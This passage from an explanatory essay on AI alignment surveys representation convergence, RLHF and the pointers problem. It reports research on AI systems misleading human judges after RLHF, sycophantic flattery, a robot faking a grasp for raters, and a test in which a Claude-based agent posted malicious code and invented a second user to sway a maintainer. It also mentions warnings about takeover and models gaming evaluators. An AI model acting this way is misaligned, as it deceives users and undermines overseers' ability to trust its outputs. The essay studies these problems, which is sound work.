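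Weak attacks mostly found bugs. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3 percent of successful attacks shifted the copies' average answer by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At a limit of 8/255, the share was 0.2 percent. A new network also learns almost nothing from bugs. When the researchers built the relabeled training set from alterations designed not to affect the copies, and chose the targets at random, the network trained on it scored 11.3 percent, close to guessing. So Ilyas and colleagues' explanation seems right for stronger attacks and wrong for many of the weakest.

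Choosing the training pictures carefully does not solve the problem either. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on pictures that were supposed to contain only robust features. It classified 84.5 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 2.0 percent under attacks of strength 8/255. A network trained on adversarial examples classified 61.6 percent correctly under the same attacks. Their explanation is that a network can build visible features out of invisible ones, so even when the pictures are full of ears and tails, it can still rely on something else. A classifier's agreement with people on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that it uses the same features they do.

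### Natural abstractions

Classifiers trained only to label small pictures may be a poor guide to more capable systems. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different learners will form roughly the same concepts as people because the world's structure makes those concepts useful.

Wentworth starts from the idea that most details of a thing stop mattering at a distance, in space or time. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone predicting how the gas will behave in a minute can ignore nearly all the details and use a few overall properties, such as temperature and volume. Wentworth conjectures that most of the physical world can be summarized like this, and that human concepts such as "tree" are roughly the summaries that remain useful far away. If so, an AI that predicts the world well should have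 a concept of trees even if no one teaches it the word.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form. Take two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 500 tosses of a bent coin and the next 500. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
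- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Now suppose that two learners make the same predictions about the tosses, and that their summaries, Λ and Λ′, each meet both conditions exactly. Given Λ, the two halves are independent. But Λ′ can be computed from either half, and anything that can be computed from either of two independent quantities must be constant. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. The two summaries therefore carry the same information, even if the learners store it differently.

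The argument also applies to concepts that depend on human responses. Data about the air alone doesn't show where residents draw the line between clean and foul. But if a learner also observes the residents, their shared standard is close to a natural latent, because one batch of a thousand phone calls reveals it about as well as another, and it explains why the batches resemble each other. This is a reason to expect a network that learns from human writing to form such concepts, even where nothing outside people corresponds to them.

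Wentworth's 2020 post *Alignment by Default* suggests that developers might get a system with roughly human values without having solved alignment in theory. A network that learns to predict a great deal of data about people might need a concept of what they value. If developers then train it further on imperfect examples of good behavior, training might settle on that concept, because the network already has it and it fits the examples well. Wentworth put the chance of such an outcome at about 10 percent.

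A network that has a concept may not pursue what the concept describes. The air-quality agent shared the residents' concept of clean air but pursued only empty roads. Even if every capable network had the human concept of a good life, further training could give a network a goal based on a related concept instead, such as whatever its human raters approve of. Shared concepts would still make a good goal easier to specify.

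Yudkowsky expects less overlap. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that the contents of a large language model are probably so alien that they would not translate into human thoughts even if researchers could read them. In a 2024 reply to Wentworth, he said he would not be surprised if an AI had the concept of electrons, because it helps any learner predict the world. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern action, and the largest in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system with nothing like human effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He puts human values in this last group too, so the dispute is mostly about concepts like clean air rather than diamonds.

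### How to compare two networks

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that capable networks will develop similar internal representations, even when they have learned from different data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are similarly partial records of the same event.

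Inside a network, each input becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors directly, because the lists may have different lengths and the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. They can, however, compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, and used this score:

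score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of picture-caption pairs, Nₓ(i) is the set of the k pictures closest to picture i in the vision network, and Nᵧ(i) is the set of the k captions closest to caption i in the language model. If k is 10 and the two sets have three pairs in common, pair i contributes 0.3.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors tended to match those of the vision networks, even though it had learned from text alone. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, the ones that could do more tasks also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. But the match between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbors on average. This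 is still far more than chance, since the expected score for two unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with k = 10 neighbors and n = 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

One of their examples concerns a property that philosophers treat as response-dependent. They built a map of colors from how often colors occur near each other in photographs, and compared it with maps taken from language models. Both looked roughly like the arrangement that people perceive, with similar colors side by side. This suggests that a learner can recover something of human color vision without having eyes. (Cameras record color in a way designed for human eyes, though, and people wrote the text, so neither source is independent of human vision.)

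Huh and colleagues also list reasons to doubt that networks will converge. A picture probably can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and networks can't converge on information that only one of them receives. A system built for a single purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Developers also often try to imitate human abilities, so networks may resemble each other partly because the same community designed them with similar aims.

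### What remains after calibration

Some measures of similarity produce high scores by chance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not just nearest neighbors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA's chance level rises with the length of a network's vectors when the number of test items stays the same. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Larger networks usually have longer vectors and more layers, so they can seem to converge even if they don't.

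The correction is to find out how high the score would be if there were nothing to find. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. They then took the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and computed

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

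where s is the original score. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is about 0.14. Identical representations still score 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the score based on shared neighbors hardly changed, staying at about 0.85. The distances between neighbors also didn't match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are close together but not on the overall shape of the space.

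In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. Shared neighbors are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. They devised a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one tree, which always takes 1,023 links, and counted how many links two networks shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with the models' ability. So convergence on which things belong together extends beyond near neighbors.

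The networks agreed less when exact distances counted. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log D − log D′| / t), where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and t sets how much mismatch to tolerate. With t at 1, the global score kept 83.0 percent of its value. At 0.1 it kept 34.9 percent, and at 0.01 only 5.5 percent. The local score fell at nearly the same rate. Some drop was inevitable, since at a tolerance of 0.01 a 1 percent difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 37 percent. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself. Greater ability seems to bring networks closer on which things are related, but much less on how closely they are related.

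Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that would account for this. In their model, a network's vector for an object X is

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has. For a lemon, "yellow" and "sour" would be 1 and "metallic" would be 0. M(X) lists the strength the network gives to each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A assigns each attribute a direction in the network's space. Z is the same for all networks, but the strengths and directions depend on each network's design and training.

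If this model is right, convergence may give networks much of what they need to understand human values without giving them the same priorities. Two networks could both represent a remark as honest and cruel but weight those attributes differently, which could lead them to different choices about whether to make the remark.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that models' representations match better for common words than for rare ones. The noise in a word's representation seems to shrink with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the noise. This is discouraging for anyone relying on shared concepts to anchor an agent's objectives, because the agent's worst errors are likely to come in unusual situations.

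### Comparisons with human judgment

Networks can resemble each other without resembling people, because different classifiers learn many of the same patterns that are invisible to people. Some recent studies therefore compare networks directly with human judgments.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that accept both pictures and text to rate, from 1 to 9, how similar two rocks looked, for all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs. From each model's ratings they calculated a map with eight dimensions in which similar rocks lie close together, rotated it to fit a map based on human ratings, and measured the correlation along each dimension. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged 0.76. GPT-4o matched people closely on how light or dark a rock was (0.93) but poorly on whether it was reddish or greenish (0.32).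 When the researchers allowed its map ten dimensions, the color correlation rose to 0.80, so the model did have the information, but it was spread across more dimensions than the first map allowed.

The researchers also used the maps to predict how people would sort rocks into ten geological types. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 made better predictions than the map based on people's own ratings. This may be partly because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made that map noisier. The models had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and they answered the same kind of question that people had. The study is good evidence that such models can reproduce human similarity judgments, but it does not show that they rely on the same dimensions in other tasks.

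In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) found that the most capable vision models were not the most humanlike. This suggests that greater ability does not by itself lead networks toward human concepts. They compared networks with about 12,000 people, who looked at three objects at a time and chose the odd one out, making some 4.7 million choices in total. Networks that had learned to sort about a million photographs into only eight broad classes matched the human judgments better than otherwise identical networks that had learned the usual 1,000 classes. They also matched them better than all the large pretrained models in the study, including CLIP and DINOv3.

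To create the eight classes, Mehta and Bonner found the three directions along which an existing network's vectors for the photographs varied most. They split the photographs at the middle of each direction, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, and trained a new network from scratch to predict a photograph's group. When the groups came from CLIP, the new network was closer to people than the 1,000-class network was for 82 percent of the 1,854 objects. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, about 1 percent of the total, networks with broad classes beat a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

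The test itself may be part of the explanation. When two of the objects are animals and the third is a vehicle, broad categories are enough to pick the odd one out. A network that has learned only broad categories will do well on such questions, but it would be bad at telling two breeds of dog apart. Mehta and Bonner themselves say that human vision also needs to learn finer distinctions.

These results also don't show that the networks found human categories on their own, because the choice of groups used as labels clearly matters. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, but someone or something has to choose which three. One set of groups came from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote. Another used three distinctions known to matter in human vision: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. That worked too, though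 slightly less well. Networks trained on groups based on raw pixel values resembled the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains less than an untrained network did. Human labels are not essential, however, since groups from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions, gave results similar to CLIP's.

A network's training objective also affects how closely its perception matches that of humans. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks of the same design on a mixture of two objectives: a discriminative one, which rewards labeling pictures correctly, and a generative one, which rewards capturing how likely different pictures are to occur. They set the balance with a parameter α, which ranged from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). In all six comparisons with people, which included judgments of glossiness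 and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the most humanlike network had an intermediate α, often near 0.5.

Many networks group things in roughly similar ways, and suitable training can bring them closer to human perception, sometimes with very little human guidance. These results fit a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than a strong one. The strong version, which holds that any capable learner ends up with human concepts whatever its training, does not fit them well.

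These studies provide little evidence about the concepts Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about, however. They deal with rocks, household objects and photographs with captions, where even Yudkowsky expects a good deal of overlap. None of them tests whether a network applies "fair" or "humiliating" to the same cases as people do, or whether it would continue to in situations nobody has described. Large language models use such words fluently, which is some evidence that they have the concepts. But we would also expect fluency in familiar cases from a model whose concepts diverge from ours only in unfamiliar ones.

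### Contents that humans cannot express

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that some states of an AI system may have contents that humans do not or cannot express. They call this alien content.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is AlphaGo. They note that people naturally describe game-playing programs as if they had human thoughts. A chess commentator might say that a program doesn't mind being several pawns behind if it has more space on the board. This attributes a content to the program, which raises the question of what would make the attribution correct. Cappelen and Dever think that what a state means may depend on how the system came to have it. A human player learns the idea of space from teachers and books, whereas a program like AlphaGo develops its internal states largely by playing against itself. Because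 its history is so different, they find it highly plausible that some of its contents are alien.

Measures of similarity between networks can't establish what their internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. If the state represents dogs, its response to the horse is an error, but if it represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, there is no error. The pattern of activity is the same either way. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for, which requires tracing how the network works rather than only comparing it with another network.

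Content can be unfamiliar without being alien in Cappelen and Dever's stronger sense. A Go program might group all the positions in which a player can threaten two distant corners with one move. Players may have no word for that group, but a sentence can describe it well enough. Inexpressible content could not be described in any way a person could understand. The invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 may come close. Researchers can calculate them and measure their effects, but nobody can say what they pick out in a picture.

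Concepts that people cannot express would matter less in AlphaGo than in a general agent. AlphaGo succeeds by winning, and anyone who knows the rules of Go can check whether it has won, however strange the reasons for its moves. If people could not express a general agent's learned objective, they might watch it succeed repeatedly without being able to say what it was trying to do.

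## Objectives scored by human raters

Even if people can't say what an agent is trying to do, they can usually say which of two results they like better. Many chatbot developers rely on this in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the chatbot to give answers that people would choose.

### From comparisons to a score

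*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, judged them equal, or said that they weren't comparable. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while the agent learned to behave in ways that the model scored highly. The agent's new behavior then supplied new clips to compare.

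People typically made each comparison within three to five seconds, and they saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. One simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to score backflips, and the robot trained on it did a much less elegant backflip.

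With a chatbot, raters compare pieces of writing. Suppose a user remarks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how long it is. Answer A gives the length and agrees about the Moon. Answer B gives the length and corrects the mistake. The reward model assigns each answer a number r and predicts the rater's choice from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

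If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Over thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices.

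The prediction of which clip a rater will prefer depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards, so adding 10 to both would not change it. Christiano and Leike's team compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

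Developers next train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. For each prompt x, training aims to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π gives the probability of each answer y from the chatbot, π_base gives the same for the starting model, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A larger β makes drifting cheaper. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, which is

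π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)).

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent. Training raises A's share to about 40 percent with β at 1 and to 83 percent with β at 3. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, but with stronger training the model usually agrees with users about the Moon.

### What a rater can see

This score is anchored to a narrow kind of human judgment. It is a network's prediction of which output certain people would choose, given what they could see and how long they had to look. In the air-quality example, it corresponds to the verdicts residents give on the phone, including residents who live above the carbon monoxide.

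A simulated robot that OpenAI trained to grasp an object instead learned to hold its empty hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The robot could have learned this without any idea of deceiving anyone. If raters couldn't tell a real grasp from a hand in the way, both would earn the same reward, and training would not favor the real one.

"Looks to the rater as if the hand is holding the object" is a response-dependent property, and the robot achieved it. Whether the hand is holding the object doesn't depend on anyone's response. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters to judge depth. They could do this because they knew the hand was empty. (Cases where nobody can find out raise a harder problem, about values that concern what people cannot observe.)

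### Convincing without being correct

The robot's trick was simple enough that a second camera would have exposed it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are similarly fooled when they judge written work, using two tasks with reliable answer keys.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more money when they were right. They didn't know whether the model that produced an output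 had been through RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the answer key. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

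| What the model trained on | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Judges approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was barely more correct. After models were trained on judgments of arguments, judges choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

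Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model's programs were harder to read, which forced the judges to rely on their tests, and some faulty programs passed every test. The trained reading-comprehension models were better at making up convincing evidence, such as statistics, and less likely to contradict themselves within an argument.

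Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer keys. These models did become more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the problem came from the approximate score and not from reinforcement learning itself. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model would get more answers right but might also argue more persuasively for its wrong ones, so the size of the effect in today's systems is uncertain.

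### Agreement and flattery

Raters can also reward the wrong thing without being fooled, because they enjoy it. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

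Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes some of the tests in more detail. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by readers. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of these cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot gave 25 percent higher ratings of how right they had been and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

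A developer who trained on those ratings would be training for flattery, and something like this seems to have happened in practice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such lapses to giving short-term preferences too much weight in training.

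Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

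The researchers next tested whether this bias predicts what happens under stronger selection. They drew several responses from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement, and more likely to be truthful on the others. They also showed mathematically that strong selection depends more on the highest rewards than on the average. A few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can therefore increase sycophancy even when the average favors correction, just as a long enough search will select an overrated picture of green goo.

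They propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. In the Great Wall example, a λ of 1 would lower A's reward from 1.5 to 0.5, the same as B's, and the chatbot would keep agreeing 20 percent of the time. Their formula gives the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in agreement, so the chatbot still learns as much as possible of what it would otherwise have learned from raters. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement. A chatbot can endorse a claim through emphasis, without saying that it is true, and if the detector is imperfect, the chatbot would tend to learn the forms of agreement it misses.

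Sycophancy has sources other than human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families, at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on example answers, and after that on preferences between answers. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular option was correct, and measured how far the claim moved them toward that option. Every base model already leaned toward such claims, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong.

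When a model had answered correctly and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had given with the most confidence. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency to give way was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage of training.

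These were mostly small models answering with a single letter, without a chance to reason first. Even so, the results make it hard to blame sycophancy on raters alone. Raters' tastes could still influence models through the example answers, which sometimes come from older chatbots. Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, suggests that differences in preference data and test design may partly explain the disagreement.

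Comparisons can also leave out things raters care about a great deal. A rater with strong views on immigration can't express them by choosing between two neutral answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion changed during training. The example answers they were trained on largely determined these positions. Preference training on standard datasets usually changed them much less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different values, preference training could change the models' positions.

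### AI judges and written principles

A developer can replace the human rater with another AI model. This model reads both answers and picks one according to written principles, such as an instruction to prefer the more honest answer. Its choices then train the reward model as a person's would. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is a well-known example.

Suppose the principles tell the judge to favor answers that correct factual mistakes. In the Great Wall example, this might swap the two rewards, giving B 1.5 and A 0.5. With β at 1, training would then cut the chatbot's agreement rate from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, because the bias they describe comes from what raters prefer rather than from how the reward model fits those preferences.

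The swap also means that people decide what the principles say but no longer decide each case. If a principle mentions honesty, the score depends on what the judge counts as honest. A judge that has learned from human writing may apply the word much as people do in ordinary cases, and some evidence suggests that AI models can handle simple classifications well. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to classify whether responses supported or opposed a position, and it matched human judgment in 92 percent of the cases they checked. That task is much easier than deciding whether a long argument is misleading.

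An AI judge can read a long passage in seconds and doesn't get tired, but it may have biases of its own. In Yao and colleagues' tests, merely mentioning an option made every model more likely to choose it, and insisting on an answer generally moved models more than suggesting it tentatively. Those models were answering questions, not grading other models' work, but a judge with the same weakness might score an answer higher for sounding confident.

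The judge might also share blind spots with the chatbot it is grading. A picture altered to fool one image classifier often fools others too. If something similar holds for text, training could find answers that score highly because of patterns that human raters would not notice or care about. An AI judge also has no advantage when the evidence itself is misleading, and it could be fooled by the same empty hand if given the same camera view of the robot.

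### Better-informed raters

Christiano now sees the gap between high ratings and real help as part of a much larger danger. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field, Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores and does not teach them to help people. They also said that models are learning to game the grading.

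Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project. It then invented a second user to help persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The example shows that a current model can manipulate a person whose approval it needs. It is weaker evidence that ratings cause such behavior, since the agent was trying to complete a task and the maintainer wasn't rating it for training. The three-year forecast also depends on other things, including how fast AI improves.

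Better raters could plausibly close some of the gap. People can judge difficult work well if they have enough time, and groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task. Developers can also collect ratings throughout training, which Christiano and Leike's team found kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models would be less sycophantic if the people who write the prompts didn't also rate the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

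AI can also help raters. An assistant might break a long task into parts that a person can check, write tests for a program, or point out flaws in an argument. Two models might also argue opposite sides while a person decides which side is right. Such help seems most promising where finding an error is hard but confirming it is easy. A rater who has failed to find a bug after ten minutes may see it within seconds once an assistant supplies an input that crashes the program.

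Wen and colleagues observe, however, that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. Their own results also suggest that extra time isn't enough. The reward model for judging arguments was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, but optimizing against it raised the error rate of the later, hurried judges by 15.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the Chatbot Arena reward model. The two reward models differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that careful ratings are worse, but it counts against the idea that removing the time limit would solve the problem.

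Hinton compares people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. An AI assistant might help the rater, but the rater would then have to know when to trust the assistant, which developers have also trained to score well on something. Testing the assistant may not show when to trust it. Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

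Flattery is a different problem, because the rater may already know most of the facts. The people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment knew more about their own quarrels than any outside expert could, but they still gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. They were probably missing the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic chatbot mentioned less often. A developer could show raters that point of view first, or ask them to rate the advice a month later, when they know whether the friendship survived. These ratings would be better informed, but far slower and more expensive to collect than a choice made in five seconds.

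## Values that concern what people cannot observe

Better-informed raters can help only with facts that somebody can find out, but people also care about facts they will never learn. A woman whose brother went missing ten years ago may hope that he is living happily somewhere, even if she never hears of it. An agent that served this hope would have to aim for her brother to be happy, even if his happiness never affects anything she sees.

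Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most human values concern things people cannot directly observe. People infer trees, cars and each other's moods from the raw data their eyes and ears supply. In a model of the world, such things are latent variables, which are assumed to exist but not directly observed. People value the trees and the moods, not the patterns of light, so what they want depends on latent variables in their own models. The pointers problem is to work out what those variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in an agent's model of it.

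Let X be everything the woman observes, let Z be the latent variables in her model, and let u(Z) be how good each state of those variables is by her standards. She never sees Z, so she has to rely on an estimate:

E_H[u(Z) | X].

This is the average of u(Z) over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely her model H makes each of them given X. An agent that wants to help her could maximize at least three different things:

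- E_H[u(Z) | X], her own estimate after she has seen X. The agent can raise this by controlling what she sees.
- E_H[u(Z) | a], the value she would predict if the agent told her its planned action a. This is only as good as her understanding of the action.
- E_A[u(T(Y)) | a], the value the agent predicts using its own model A. Here Y stands for the latent variables in the agent's model, and T translates them into hers.

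She would want the agent to maximize the third, with the right T. But nobody knows how to specify T in general, and some of her variables may have no translation.

### Ranking pictures of two worlds

Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In world A, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, while world B has no genocide. The person can look at only a few pictures of each world, and none of them shows the killing.

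Suppose a genocide makes a world worse by 1,000 points, and A would otherwise be worth 62 and B 60. The person sees nothing wrong in either world, gives each a 1 percent chance of hiding a genocide, and so takes 10 points off each. The person therefore ranks A first, with an estimate of 52 against 50 for B. But A does hide a genocide, so by the person's own standards it is worth −938.

A third world, C, is the same as A except that a television crew has found the mass graves. One of the pictures shows the broadcast, and the person ranks C last. An AI that learns from these rankings could conclude that the person objects to mass graves being shown on the news, and it would then favor worlds where killings stay hidden. This could happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, because it chose the pictures without knowing which details mattered.

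A more suspicious person would do no better, because raising the chance of a hidden genocide to 20 percent for both A and B would lower both estimates equally and leave A ahead. The hurried raters who accepted faulty programs could have found the bugs with more time, but no amount of time spent on these pictures would reveal the genocide.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them, but people can't foresee everything that follows from an action. Some actions may not fit into their picture of the world. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker would have had no way to evaluate.

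Watching what people do is not enough to learn their values either. If two people cannot affect strangers in a distant city, they may behave in exactly the same way even though only one of them cares about those strangers. An AI that learned only from their behavior could not discover this difference, which might matter a great deal once the AI could affect the city.

### When the agent has no matching variable

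Wentworth's strangest case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what an agent should do about this value.

One commenter thought this was harmless because a person who learned that there are no ghosts would drop the ghost variable and keep their other values, such as protecting a family. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of the example that is harder to dismiss, in which people in some community explain nearly all of their morality, including honesty and the ban on murdering relatives, as a way to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. A clever AI might predict how they would react to learning the truth, but they might not trust that reaction themselves and might want help thinking about what to value next.

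Demski also gives the more ordinary example of depression, which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another rather than a single underlying condition. An AI might model each of these links in detail and have no variable for depression. Its detailed knowledge should make it better at helping depressed people, but they have asked it to cure something that does not appear in its model. It could persuade them that they are cured, which is not what they want, or it could adopt their cruder model and lose the knowledge that made it useful.

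A natural response is to look for the best translation between the two models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal definition for the simplest kind. If λ(s) is the list of features a person uses to describe a situation s, and λ̂(s) is the AI's list, a linear translation is a linear function Ψ with

Ψ(λ̂(s)) = λ(s) for every situation s.

Under this definition, translation must fail if an AI's features are identical for a contented man and a miserable man with a fixed grin, because no Ψ can tell them apart. With a less extreme mismatch, a translation might be right in most situations and wrong in a few.

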